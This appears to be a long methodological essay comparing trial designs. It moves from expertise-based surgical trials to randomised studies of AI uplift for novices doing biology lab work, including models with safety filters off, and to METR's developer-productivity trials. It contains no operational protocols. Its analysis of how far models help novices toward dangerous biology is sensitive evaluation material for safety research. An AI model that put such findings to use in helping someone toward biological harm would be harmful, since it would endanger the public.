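Two trials of coronary bypass surgery allow a rough comparison of the designs. Both compared operating on a beating heart ("off-pump") with using a heart-lung machine ("on-pump"). The ROOBY trial was conventional and let trainees operate. The CORONARY trial was expertise-based, and its surgeons needed more than two years' experience after residency and more than 100 operations of the relevant kind. Surgeons switched 12.4 per cent of off-pump patients to on-pump surgery in ROOBY and 7.9 per cent in CORONARY. In ROOBY, the risk of death over five years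 was 28 per cent higher with off-pump surgery. In CORONARY it was 8 per cent higher, which is compatible with no difference. These results are consistent with ROOBY's surgeons being less practised at the off-pump method, but the two trials' margins of error overlap and their patients and hospitals differed.

Cook, Elders and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic review of the use of an expertise-based randomised controlled trial design*, found 43 expertise-based trials in a search that ran to 2012. Many were in psychotherapy, where therapists also tend to specialise in one approach. In the typical trial, 92 per cent of participants received their assigned treatment in full. This is encouraging, but the review did not compare these trials with conventional ones.

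### Objections to the design

The most serious objection is that the design doesn't separate expertise in an operation from the general ability of the surgeons who have it. In a conventional trial a gifted surgeon operates in both arms, so the effect of their talent largely cancels out, but in an expertise-based trial it benefits only one arm. If the best surgeons have all taken up operation B, B will look better than it is. Cook, Campbell and colleagues (2018), in *Surgeons’ and methodologists’ perceptions of utilising an expertise-based randomised controlled trial design*, interviewed 12 people with experience of surgical trials. One methodologist said they would start by asking whether anybody could be expert in both procedures, because using the same surgeons for both removes a possible source of bias.

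Devereaux and colleagues recommend having both kinds of specialist at every hospital. This prevents differences between hospitals from distorting the result, but not differences between the surgeons. In 8 of the 43 trials in the 2015 review, researchers randomly assigned the health professionals to treatments as well as the patients. This prevents self-selection, but professionals who did not choose their treatment may have to learn it for the trial, so patients may again be treated by someone with little practice in the treatment, which the design was meant to avoid.

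Critics also object that the results apply only to experts. Devereaux and colleagues agree that surgeons who have never done the winning operation should not expect the same results straight away, but argue that they can once they have acquired the same expertise. This is a good answer for a medical school deciding which operation to teach, but a hospital considering a switch also needs to know what will happen to patients while its surgeons learn. The researchers could lower the threshold to admit surgeons with only basic competence, but the lower the threshold, the more learning takes place during the trial.

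A statistical cost comes from the fact that one surgeon's patients tend to have similar results, so 50 patients of one surgeon provide less information than 50 patients of 50 surgeons. The usual correction divides the number of patients by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of patients per surgeon and ρ measures how similar one surgeon's results are. Suppose an arm has 10 surgeons with 50 patients each. If ρ is 0.02, its 500 patients provide as much information as about 250 independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, they are worth only about 85. Spreading the same 500 patients over 50 surgeons brings that back up to about 260. Conventional trials suffer less from this because each surgeon contributes patients to both arms. Only 2 of the 43 trials allowed for clustering. One assumed that ρ was 0.02, while the other measured values between about 0.1 and 0.2.

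Researchers have used very different cut-offs for who counts as an expert, including in CABRI and BARI, two trials that compared bypass surgery with angioplasty (widening the artery with a balloon).

| Trial or study | Cut-off for experience |
|---|---|
| CABRI | At least 500 procedures |
| BARI, bypass surgeons | Deaths below 2% and heart attacks below 4% in the last 100 cases |
| CORONARY | More than 100 operations and more than two years after residency |
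| Hernia trial described by Cook | 10 keyhole repairs, then 5 under supervision |
| Later analysis of the veterans' trial | More than 250 keyhole procedures |

Research on hernia surgery also uses annual figures. Köckerling, Bittner and colleagues (2016), in *Does surgeon volume matter in the outcome of endoscopic inguinal hernia repair?*, cite earlier work that set the threshold for experience at 30 keyhole repairs a year. A surgeon who did 40 last year and none before would count as experienced by that standard and by the hernia trial's, but not by the standard used for the veterans.

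No single number would suit everyone. One interviewee told Cook and Campbell's team that "some people get very good after 10, and other people it takes 40". BARI avoids this problem by judging surgeons by their results, but this favours surgeons who take on easier patients. Readers need to know the cut-off, whatever it is, but only 12 of the 43 trials reported criteria for both groups of practitioners.

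### An effect for each level of experience

Corrigan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Surgical trial design for incorporating the effects of learning*, argue that choosing the right surgeons cannot solve the problem as long as a trial reports only one average effect. They propose estimating the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE. For surgeons with experience x, it is

CATE(x) = average outcome if offered B − average outcome if offered A

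where both averages are over the patients whom surgeons with that much experience treat. The ordinary average treatment effect is the average of these values, weighted by how many patients have a surgeon at each level.

Rounded figures from the veterans' trial show why the weights matter. Suppose hernias come back after 10 per cent of keyhole repairs by less experienced surgeons, 5 per cent of those by very experienced surgeons and 5 per cent of open repairs by either group. The CATE of keyhole surgery is then 5 extra recurrences per 100 patients for the less experienced surgeons and zero for the very experienced ones. Although the operations stay the same, the average effect is 5 if less experienced surgeons treat all the patients, 2.5 if they treat half and zero if they treat none.

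A trial restricted to experts would show no difference, but if a health service switched everyone to keyhole surgery because of that result, it would harm patients whose surgeons were still learning. A trial with a representative mix of surgeons would give the right average for that mix. But surgeons gain experience with every operation, so the mix may have changed by the time hospitals act on the result. On this view, the 4-point difference in the earlier example accurately describes what those surgeons would achieve now, but it is biased as an estimate of how the operations compare when surgeons are equally practised at both.

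Corrigan and colleagues want researchers to plan for the CATE from the start, for instance by recruiting surgeons at particular levels of experience and balancing the two operations within each level. In 2023 they knew of no forthcoming trials designed this way. They acknowledge that the CATE can help choose an operation for patients whose surgeon has done 20 cases, but cannot show what would happen if those patients went to a surgeon who had done 300, because experienced surgeons may treat different kinds of patients. Finding that out would require randomly assigning the surgeon's experience as well as the operation, which is rarely practical.

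### Buxton's law

Researchers also have to decide when to run the trial. The economist Martin Buxton led an evaluation of heart transplantation in the UK, and *Health technology assessment in the United Kingdom* describes how difficult it was to assess a technology that kept changing. Buxton's law, named after him, is that it is always too early to evaluate a new technology until, suddenly, it is too late.

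Randomised trials of keyhole gallbladder surgery came too late because, as Cook recounts, the operation had spread so quickly that much of the profession was already convinced of its value. When a trial of D2, a more extensive operation for stomach cancer, found more complications than with the standard operation, critics replied that the trial had come too early because the surgeons were still learning D2. Most methodologists would start a trial once the operation has settled but before many surgeons have adopted it. As Corrigan and colleagues point out, many surgeons in such a trial will be new to the operation, so good timing does not remove the problem of learning.

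The IDEAL framework sets out five stages for surgical innovation: idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. In the first two stages, a few surgeons try an operation and refine it. During exploration, more surgeons take it up, and researchers study their learning curves and how much results vary between surgeons and patients. Researchers run the large randomised trial in the assessment stage and look for rare or late effects in the long-term study stage.

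Thomas Chalmers, an early advocate of randomised trials, thought randomisation should begin with the first patient. He argued that if nobody knows which operation is better, a random draw gives every patient a fair chance of getting the better one. Early randomisation would also let researchers record the new operation's learning curve alongside a comparison group, though a result from the first few cases can quickly become obsolete as the technique changes.

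Lilford and colleagues proposed "tracker trials" in 2000 as a way round this. Researchers would randomise from early on, add new versions of the operation as they appeared, and track their effects in the analysis. Once the technique had settled, the study would continue as a conventional trial. The design looks well suited to AI, which changes often, but Cook reported in 2009 that nobody had yet carried out a full tracker trial.

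### What DECIDE-AI asks about users' learning

The IDEAL framework also influenced DECIDE-AI, a reporting checklist for studies of medical AI. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) developed it with 151 experts from 18 countries and set it out in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. The checklist covers small, early studies in which software advises clinicians about real patients. Item 14b concerns users' learning curves.

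DECIDE-AI sets standards for reporting, not for how to run a study. Researchers can therefore fully satisfy item 14b by stating that they did not evaluate learning curves and explaining why.

The experts also discussed how clinicians' trust in an AI system changes as they see its results. Vasey and colleagues say understanding this is essential for deciding when a comparative trial should start collecting data. But they left trust out of the checklist because researchers had no generally accepted way to measure it.

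### Practised AI users against practised non-users

Surgical trials cannot show whether an expertise-based design would work for AI, so the case for using it there relies on reasoning. Suppose a law firm wants to know whether AI improves contract review. Twenty of its lawyers have used an AI system every day for a year, and twenty others have always worked without one. Researchers randomly assign each of 800 contracts to a lawyer in one of the two groups. Graders who do not know which group reviewed a contract then count the problems the lawyer caught.

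Matching lawyers to their usual way of working would remove a form of differential expertise bias whose direction may reverse over time. When a tool is new, participants may have years of practice without it and only hours with it, so a conventional trial underestimates what practised users gain. Once people rely on AI every day, those in the control arm have to give up their usual tool, and the trial may exaggerate the advantage of AI over people who are used to working without it. Matching would also let the trial include people who refuse to work without AI, as some software developers do. One practical obstacle in surgery, the patient's relationship with a particular surgeon, would not arise with contracts.

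The drawback is that the researchers have randomised the contracts but not the lawyers. Suppose the AI users catch 80 per cent of the problems and the others catch 70 per cent. The firm can conclude that it should send contracts to the first group, but not that AI adds 10 percentage points. The AI users may have been better lawyers to begin with. If they would have caught 74 per cent had they never taken up AI, the uplift is only 6 points. Testing them without AI today would not settle this, because a year of relying on it may have weakened their unaided skills. Records of both groups' work from before anyone used AI would help if the contracts were similar.

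Devereaux and colleagues proposed their design for established operations, but AI systems change quickly. Anthropic alone published system cards for both Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026. A lawyer with a year's daily practice may have used several models in that time. Habits such as giving the model enough background and checking its citations probably carry over to the next one, while tricks for getting round a particular model's faults may become useless. A cut-off such as "one year of daily use" could therefore mean something different from one trial to the next. The CATE estimated for users with 200 hours' practice could also change with the model, even if their skill did not.

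People practised at working without AI will also become harder to find, and those who remain may be unusual. Some will distrust AI, while others will work for employers that forbid it. The second group is more useful to researchers, because a rule, rather than their own ability or attitude, kept them from using AI. But their employers may differ from others in clients and training, much as hospitals differ in a surgical trial.

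The design might work better for comparing two AI systems. If half the firm's lawyers use one assistant every day and half use another, both groups are practised and neither is scarce. The lawyers may still differ in ability if they chose their own assistants. The firm could avoid that by assigning the assistants at random and letting everyone practise for three months before distributing the contracts. Surgeons cannot easily spend years learning an operation that a researcher picked for them, but a firm can reasonably ask employees to spend three months with an assigned AI system. Three months would be enough only if most of the learning happens in that time and neither developer replaces its model before the contracts go out.

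## Misuse-risk trials with novices

Misuse-risk trials usually recruit people who lack the dangerous skill in question, because the main worry is that a model could replace years of training. Many participants are also new to using AI. If a trial finds no benefit, the model may have had little to offer, or the participants may not have learned how to get help from it. The largest laboratory trial of this kind took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, and a later study of its records gives some evidence about which explanation fits.

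### 153 novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the trial in full. Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to an AI arm and 76 to a control arm. Over eight weeks, participants could each attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that used harmless materials and together modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to work out how to do each task themselves and could attempt it as often as they liked.

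Before random assignment, all participants took a four-hour course in using AI. It covered writing prompts, working with images and documents, and dealing with made-up answers, but used no examples from the study. The AI arm could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The control arm could use the internet with AI tools blocked. Four of the 76 control participants later said they had occasionally used AI to help with the study, but excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

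The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people in the AI arm (5.2 per cent) and five in the control arm (6.6 per cent) did so. The AI arm had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8 per cent of the AI arm succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the control arm, and the AI users who succeeded did so about six days sooner on average. This difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance in the full group. It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, but that comparison is less reliable because attendance could depend on how well the work was going.

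Because so few people finished, the researchers also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis they had not planned. It estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95 per cent range 0.74 to 2.62). The estimated probability that AI helped at all was about 86 per cent. For the three core tasks together, the estimated multiplier was 1.32 (range 0.69 to 2.35).

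### What nine completions can show

The researchers had planned for far more people to finish. Their pilot work suggested success rates of 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. A separate panel of subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 27 and 12 per cent. With only nine completions in total, the trial had little statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect of a given size.

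Hong and colleagues express this in odds, the number of successes divided by the number of failures. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the success rate would have risen from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. The trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting that, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, to about 17 per cent. As Active Site points out, one or two lucky participants could change the main result. With two more completions, the AI arm would have had the higher success rate, at 7.8 per cent compared with 6.6.

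The trial was still informative. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, says in its *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. The trial also showed how often novices succeed without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. For these users and models, the pooled estimate makes it unlikely that AI more than tripled the success rate on a typical task.

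### Whether participants learned to use the models

Eight weeks is long for an uplift study and gives participants time to get better at using AI. But the researchers did not test AI proficiency directly, so the evidence on learning comes from surveys and usage logs.

In weeks 2 and 8 the researchers asked both arms about the value of AI. Between the two surveys, the AI users' belief that the models had helped them fell, while the control arm's belief that AI would have helped them rose. The two arms reported similar effort and frustration, so general discouragement does not explain the fall. Participants may never have learned to get much out of the models, or they may have learned where the models were unreliable, which is part of proficiency. The work had also changed. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but ran into many wrong answers in molecular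 cloning, so someone who spent more of the later weeks on cloning had good reason to think less of AI without having become any better or worse at using it.

According to the logs, 40 per cent of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although the four-hour course had included exercises on image tools. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the researchers could not count images sent to Claude. It is also unclear how much not uploading images hurt participants' performance. Those who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, the only task with enough successes for this analysis.

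Use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (word fragments). Heavier users did not clearly do better. Their odds of success at cell culture were an estimated 1.39 times as high, with a 95 per cent range of 0.71 to 2.73. That range is compatible with anything from a moderate disadvantage to a large benefit. Participants also chose how much to use the models. Someone whose cells keep dying will ask more questions than someone whose cells are thriving, which could hide a real benefit.

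Participants' experience with AI before the trial also did not clearly change how much they gained from using it. This test was weak too, because the trial was already too small to detect the overall effect, and detecting a difference in uplift between two halves of a trial requires about four times as many participants as detecting an overall uplift of the same size.

The AI arm's models changed during the trial. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available with about twelve sessions left, and Claude Opus 4.1 with five left. A participant who did better in August than in July might have improved at prompting or laboratory work, or might have had a better model.

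The main outcome also mixes different stages of learning. It counts whether a person who started as a beginner completed the tasks at any point in eight weeks, and participants spent some of that time learning to use both the pipettes and the chatbots. The researchers would have had to give both arms a new task of known difficulty at the end to measure what people could do after eight weeks of practice. Hong and colleagues accept that using the chatbots effectively may take more prompting skill than participants had or developed, and that more proficient novices might have achieved more.

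### Wrong advice as well as unpractised hands

In November 2026, a team from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and from RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed the AI arm's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the cloning task. The reanalysis complicates some readers' interpretation of the trial as evidence that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people get only by doing it. Participants began the cloning task by planning on a computer, and had to choose the right materials and method before doing anything by hand.

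| Stage of the cloning task | People in the AI arm |
|---|---|
| Assigned to use AI | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

Only 29 of the 60 people started the hands-on work with a plan that could succeed, and 12 of them, or 41 per cent, finished. The original analysis had counted 56 as requesting the correct materials, but many of them had requested several options at once, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. On that count only 12 of 56, or 21 per cent, finished, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle.

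If everyone who requested materials had started with a workable plan and 41 per cent of them had finished, there would have been about 25 completions instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who arrived at a good plan may also have been more careful or more able. The figures also cover only the AI arm, so they show where its members failed, but not how much better they would have done than people without AI if they had received better advice. In the trial's step-by-step comparison, the AI arm was ahead at 21 of 22 stages, all except the completion of this task.

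Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice, partly because they handled low-quality prompts badly. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poor prompts much better, so the team expects that a new trial could find more uplift.

### Better models and the value of user skill

Users' skill may matter less as models improve. This is probably true of skill in phrasing requests, because a model that can interpret a vague question gives beginners some of the benefit that practised users get from asking clearly. Beginners then start at a higher level on the learning curve. If the plateau stays the same, users have less to learn, and a trial with beginners comes closer to showing what practised users can do.

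A better model may make users' skill matter less on the same tasks, but the difference can return when people attempt harder ones. Suppose beginners get usable advice from an old model 30 per cent of the time and practised users 70 per cent. With a new model the figures are 80 and 95 per cent, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 15. People then start to bring the new model harder problems, on which beginners get usable advice 20 per cent of the time and practised users 60 per cent, and the gap is back to 40. A trial that repeats the 2025 tasks with a 2026 model would keep the difficulty fixed, whereas an attacker could attempt something harder.

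Knowledge of the subject may also keep mattering after prompting technique no longer does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports an exercise in which fellows at the company with scientific backgrounds helped test the model for dangerous uses. They said that it pushed back on weak ideas and helped them sort good options from bad. They also found that they had to draw on their own expertise to frame questions that produced useful information. These are impressions from an exercise without a comparison group, but they are what one would expect, since a clearer prompt does not help a person who does not know what to ask about.

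The reanalysis is a reason for caution about relying on the 2025 result, which could become obsolete even if users learned nothing, because newer models make fewer of the mistakes that limited the AI arm's performance. However, the reanalysis compares advice, not laboratory results. Novices with a correct plan still have to carry it out, and in 2025 more than half of those who had one failed.

### Assisted novices and models alone

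Novices gained much more from AI on tasks that people can do entirely at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks relevant to both legitimate research and misuse, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. The study was a collaboration between the AI data company Scale AI, SecureBio and university researchers. Some participants could use several leading AI models, mostly from the first half of 2025, and the others could use the internet without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

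Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The study describes AI users as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a 95 per cent range of 2.63 to 6.87. AI users were right about three and a half times as often as those without AI. The two measures are close here because correct answers were rare. If unaided accuracy had been 50 per cent, the same odds ratio would have meant a rise to 81 per cent, or about 1.6 times as many correct answers.

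The contrast with the laboratory trial has at least two explanations. A model can supply the whole answer to a written question, but participants in a laboratory still have to carry out the physical work themselves. The participants also differed. Some in the Scale AI study had worked on evaluating language models or writing prompts, so they were novices at biology but not at AI.

On most of the tests, the models scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. On a test of molecular biology, assisted novices scored 25 per cent and models alone 49. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical research questions, the scores were 42 and 61 per cent. Assisted novices clearly beat the models on one test, Humanity's Last Exam, where they scored 28 per cent and the best model 21. That result is doubtful, because a few participants found the exam's questions posted in full online, and the researchers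 stopped using the exam early.

People who score lower than the model they are using must sometimes be overruling it when it is right or asking it questions poorly. Zhang and colleagues find signs of both. About 83 per cent of the assisted novices tried to check what the models told them, about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Most participants reported little trouble with the models' safeguards.

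When a model can do a task alone, its score is a rough minimum for what a practised user could achieve, because users can learn to give the model the whole question and accept its answer. This holds only if the user has the same model and, when using several, knows which one to believe. Laboratory trials have no such minimum because the models in them could not do the work without a person.

Users would also learn opposite lessons about trust from the two studies. People would have done better on the Scale AI tests if they had deferred to the models more often, but in the 2025 cloning task the models' advice was frequently wrong. So a user who has learned to trust AI on one kind of question may do worse on another, and may have to relearn when to trust it after a new model comes out.

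### Ten people who worked both with and without AI

In the Scale AI study, 47 participants with scientific and programming backgrounds each worked either with AI or without it, and most did a single task. The other ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, took written and multiple-choice tests over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Much of the evidence on short questions therefore comes from these ten people.

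Alternating lets each person serve as their own comparison, so differences in ability matter less. If everyone gradually gets better at answering biology questions, both conditions benefit about equally. The risk is carry-over, an effect of one condition that persists into the next. A participant who has just spent hours with a model may have learned terminology, facts and good places to look, and will still know them when working without it.

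Suppose the true accuracy is 17 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without it for people who have never used AI on such questions. If earlier AI sessions teach participants enough to raise their unaided accuracy to 8 per cent, the study will find a gain of 9 points instead of 12. Carry-over could also inflate the apparent gain to 14 points, if participants who have got used to AI put less effort into ordinary searching and their unaided accuracy drops to 3 per cent.

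In a drug trial, researchers can leave a gap between treatments so that the first drug clears the body. People don't forget what they have learned in the same way, and if they did, they would also lose their skill with AI. That skill presumably grew over the two months, so the average for the ten covers everything from first attempts to fairly regular use. Comparing early pairs of tasks with late ones might show whether the benefit grew, but with ten people the result would be very uncertain. The other 47 did only one task each, which avoids carry-over but can't show how users improve from task to task.

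### Developers' own trials in 2026

The human trials in Anthropic's 2026 system cards were much shorter than the laboratory trial and mostly used trained biologists. In April, Anthropic reported the Claude Mythos Preview trial described earlier, in which PhD-level biologists wrote a protocol for recovering a virus. Twelve had Mythos Preview, 10 had an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and 6 had only the internet. In a second trial, 10 biologists had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and graders judged that no plan was both highly dependent on the model's help and likely to succeed.

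| Study | Participants | Working time | Preparation or help with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 biology novices | Up to 156 hours over eight weeks | Four-hour course for both arms |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 biology novices | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | Some had prior experience with prompting |
| Anthropic, virus protocol | 28 PhD-level biologists | 16 hours over three days | None described |
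| Anthropic, catastrophic scenario | 10 PhD-level biologists | Up to 16 hours | None described |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 exercise | 5 PhD-level biologists | 16 hours | A language-model expert for each biologist |

With only ten people in each group, it is hard to compare even the models. Biologists using Opus 4.6 made 6.6 critical errors on average, while those using its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial made 5.6. The Opus 4.5 group may have done better because it could spread the same 16 hours over four days instead of three, or the difference may be chance. If the schedule or the choice of participants can outweigh the effect of a new model, a trial of this size is unlikely to detect the effect of a few more weeks' practice.

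Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write the protocol five times on its own, with additional tools. These attempts averaged 4.0 critical errors, compared with 4.3 for the biologists who used the model, so the average biologist added nothing measurable to what the model could do alone. But the best protocol by an assisted biologist had two critical errors, while the model's own attempts had between three and five. This is only weak evidence that a skilled user can still improve on the model, because there were twelve biologists and only five model attempts, which gave the biologists more chances to produce an unusually good protocol.

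The September exercise for Mythos 5.1 took the opposite approach to users' lack of AI skill by supplying each biologist with an expert. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating said they could not have completed the task without the model, but nobody attempted it without the model, so their opinion is the only evidence. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of Anthropic's chemical and biological risk assessment, urges the company to run larger human evaluations and commission independent assessments.

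Tests of other developers' models may involve no novices. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes knowledge tests, tasks that OpenAI's model carried out by itself, and an assessment by SecureBio's scientists. The model scored higher than any human expert on every knowledge test. Such scores are good evidence of how well the model can answer questions a user passes on to it, but the 2025 trial showed that they can be a poor guide to laboratory work. One of the models in that trial, OpenAI's o3, had already outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

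Release schedules are one reason trials are short. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, according to METR, whereas the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR suggests running in-depth trials separately from releases, perhaps twice a year.

### The practised and persistent user

An employer measuring productivity can reasonably care about the average worker, but the harm from misuse depends much more on the few people who get furthest, because a single success could be catastrophic no matter how many others fail. A trial's average result can look harmless even when a few participants got dangerously far.

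Suppose that 5 per cent of users have become very good at working with a model, and that the model raises their chance of completing a set of laboratory tasks from 7 to 50 per cent but doesn't help anyone else. The average completion rate then rises from 7 to about 9 per cent. In a trial the size of Active Site's, the AI arm would contain about four of these skilled users, and the researchers would expect seven completions in that arm against five in the control arm, a difference they could not distinguish from no effect.

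Persistence also raises the risk. With a 5 per cent chance of success at each attempt and 20 independent attempts, a person has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. One misunderstanding can ruin all of them, but people also learn from failure, and an attacker can wait for a better model. The 2025 trial covered some of this, because participants could repeat tasks for eight weeks. It could not show what someone might do after a year, or with the specialised tools that, METR notes, other people may take months to build on a new model.

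For these reasons, a null result from beginners is weak evidence about practised, persistent users. Uplift can be near zero when users start learning and large once their skill levels off. The trial was also too small to rule out substantial uplift even for beginners.

One reply is that most real attackers may be beginners too. Someone acting alone would probably write poor prompts and give up when experiments failed, much as trial participants might. Unlike such a person, the participants had an equipped laboratory, materials, models without safety filters, a short course and hourly pay. Hong and colleagues deliberately left out the work of acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. If people with these advantages gained little from AI, an isolated beginner with the same models would probably have gained less.

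This is a good argument about biology novices using mid-2025 models, but it is less convincing about later models, because someone new to biology may not be new to AI. Hong and colleagues expect novices' ability to get help from models to change as people become more familiar with them. A person who takes up laboratory work in 2028 may have used chatbots daily for years. There is also a selection effect, since would-be attackers who give up after a week pose little danger. Those who keep going get practice with the model even if they never set out to become good at using it.

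The most direct test of this would be to have biology novices with expert-level AI skills work in a real laboratory. Active Site's participants worked in a laboratory but had only a short course in AI. Anthropic's exercise for Mythos 5.1 provided the AI skills, but it used trained biologists and involved no laboratory work. The nearest case is the Los Alamos pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, where specialists offered help to novices who got stuck, including help with writing another prompt. Three of the five people with AI completed a three-day task on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. With only ten participants, that difference could easily be due to chance. The specialists were also experts in the subject, so their help may have conveyed some biology along with the prompting advice.

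## Productivity trials with software developers

Unlike the novices in misuse trials, experienced software developers already know how to do the work, but they have to learn how to use AI for it and when not to. METR has run two randomised trials with such developers. In the first, AI slowed them down. In the second, so many developers were reluctant to work without AI that METR does not trust the result.

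### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025 with models that are now well out of date. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose which tasks the developer could use AI for. They fixed the tasks before randomizing because AI can lead people to write more code, or split work into more pieces, without getting more done.

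When they could use AI, the developers chose their own tools. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They finished 136 tasks with AI available and 110 without it.

On average, the tasks with AI took 34 per cent longer, but they had also turned out to be slightly harder. To allow for this, the researchers estimated

log(time) = a + b · AI + c · log(forecast time without AI)

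where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not. The coefficient b compares tasks that developers had expected to take equally long without AI. It corresponds to tasks taking 19 per cent longer with AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent.

Beforehand, the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they mistakenly believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent. People improve at using a tool partly by noticing when it slows them down. These developers apparently did not notice, so practice alone may not have taught them when to work without AI.

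Much of the slowdown probably came from the setting. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers already knew them very well. The developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of Cursor's suggestions and often spent time checking or testing code they then threw away. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of tasks they had done before. The result could therefore be quite different for someone starting a small project or working in unfamiliar code.

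Each developer worked both with and without AI, and the analysis assumes that using AI on one task does not affect how long another task takes. Recht argues in *Are developers finally out of a job* (2025) that this assumption fails in the trial. For instance, a developer who has just explored part of the code with AI may finish the next task in that part faster, even without AI. Developers also chose the order of their tasks after the random assignment and sometimes worked on several at once.

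Sixteen developers are also too few to show how much the effect varies from one setting to another. A reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, assumed that it varies as much as effects in medical and economic trials do. On that assumption, repeat trials could find anything from a 55 per cent decrease in task time to a 193 per cent increase, even with the same AI. The reanalysis put the probability of a slowdown at between 66 and 79 per cent.

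### Had the developers learned to use the tool?

Nearly all the developers had used chatbots, most of them for tens or hundreds of hours, but only 44 per cent had used Cursor. They had years of practice doing the same work without AI. Surgical researchers call this kind of imbalance differential expertise bias, and here working with AI corresponds to the unfamiliar operation.

The slowdown could therefore be temporary, with developers eventually working much faster with AI than without it as they learn to use it. On average, each developer did eight or nine tasks with AI, a little under 20 hours of work. If Cursor takes several hundred hours to master, the trial ended long before most participants could have benefited.

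Becker and colleagues looked for learning effects in two main ways. They compared developers by prior experience and found similar slowdowns among those who had used Cursor before and those who had not. Previous use of chatbots or of GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, made no clear difference either. They also left out each developer's first few AI tasks, which should have reduced the slowdown if developers were losing time because they were still learning the tool. The slowdown stayed about the same even when they left out the first eight.

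Both checks could easily miss a moderate amount of learning. Suppose AI slowed newcomers to Cursor by 35 per cent and experienced users by only 5 per cent. If the two groups were equal in size, the overall slowdown would still be about 19 per cent. Judging by the trial's overall margin of error, a comparison of the groups would miss the difference more often than not. The check on task order has little data on later tasks, because the average developer did only eight or nine tasks with AI. Most of the AI tasks after the first eight must come from the few developers who did the most.

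The researchers also sorted the tasks by how many hours the developer had spent using Cursor, before and during the study. The slowdown did not clearly shrink over the first 50 hours. Beyond that, tasks took about 25 per cent less time with AI, but this figure came from a single developer. After the paper appeared online, a second developer corrected their reported experience, telling the researchers they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed this developer down, and including their tasks brings the estimated time saving for the most experienced group to about zero.

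METR responds that the participants used the tool competently. The researchers trained them at the start, checked that each could get Cursor to edit code and could undo its changes, and gave feedback during the study. They judged that the developers used Cursor about as well as the researchers did. They also acknowledge that the trial does not rule out a speedup for developers with much more experience with Cursor.

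The trial is fairly good evidence that unfamiliarity with the program in the first few hours does not fully explain the slowdown. It does not show what happens after several hundred hours of use, because only one or two participants had close to that much practice. The comparison with the researchers' own skill does not help much, since the researchers may also have had much left to learn. Even a clear speedup among long-term users would be hard to interpret, because some of it could come from those users becoming slower without AI.

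### A second trial that developers were reluctant to join

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 to see how the effect was changing. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, along with their reasons for doubting them. The trial covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

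| | Early 2025 | Late 2025, returning developers | Late 2025, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Projects | Large and mature | The developers' existing projects | More varied, some smaller and newer |
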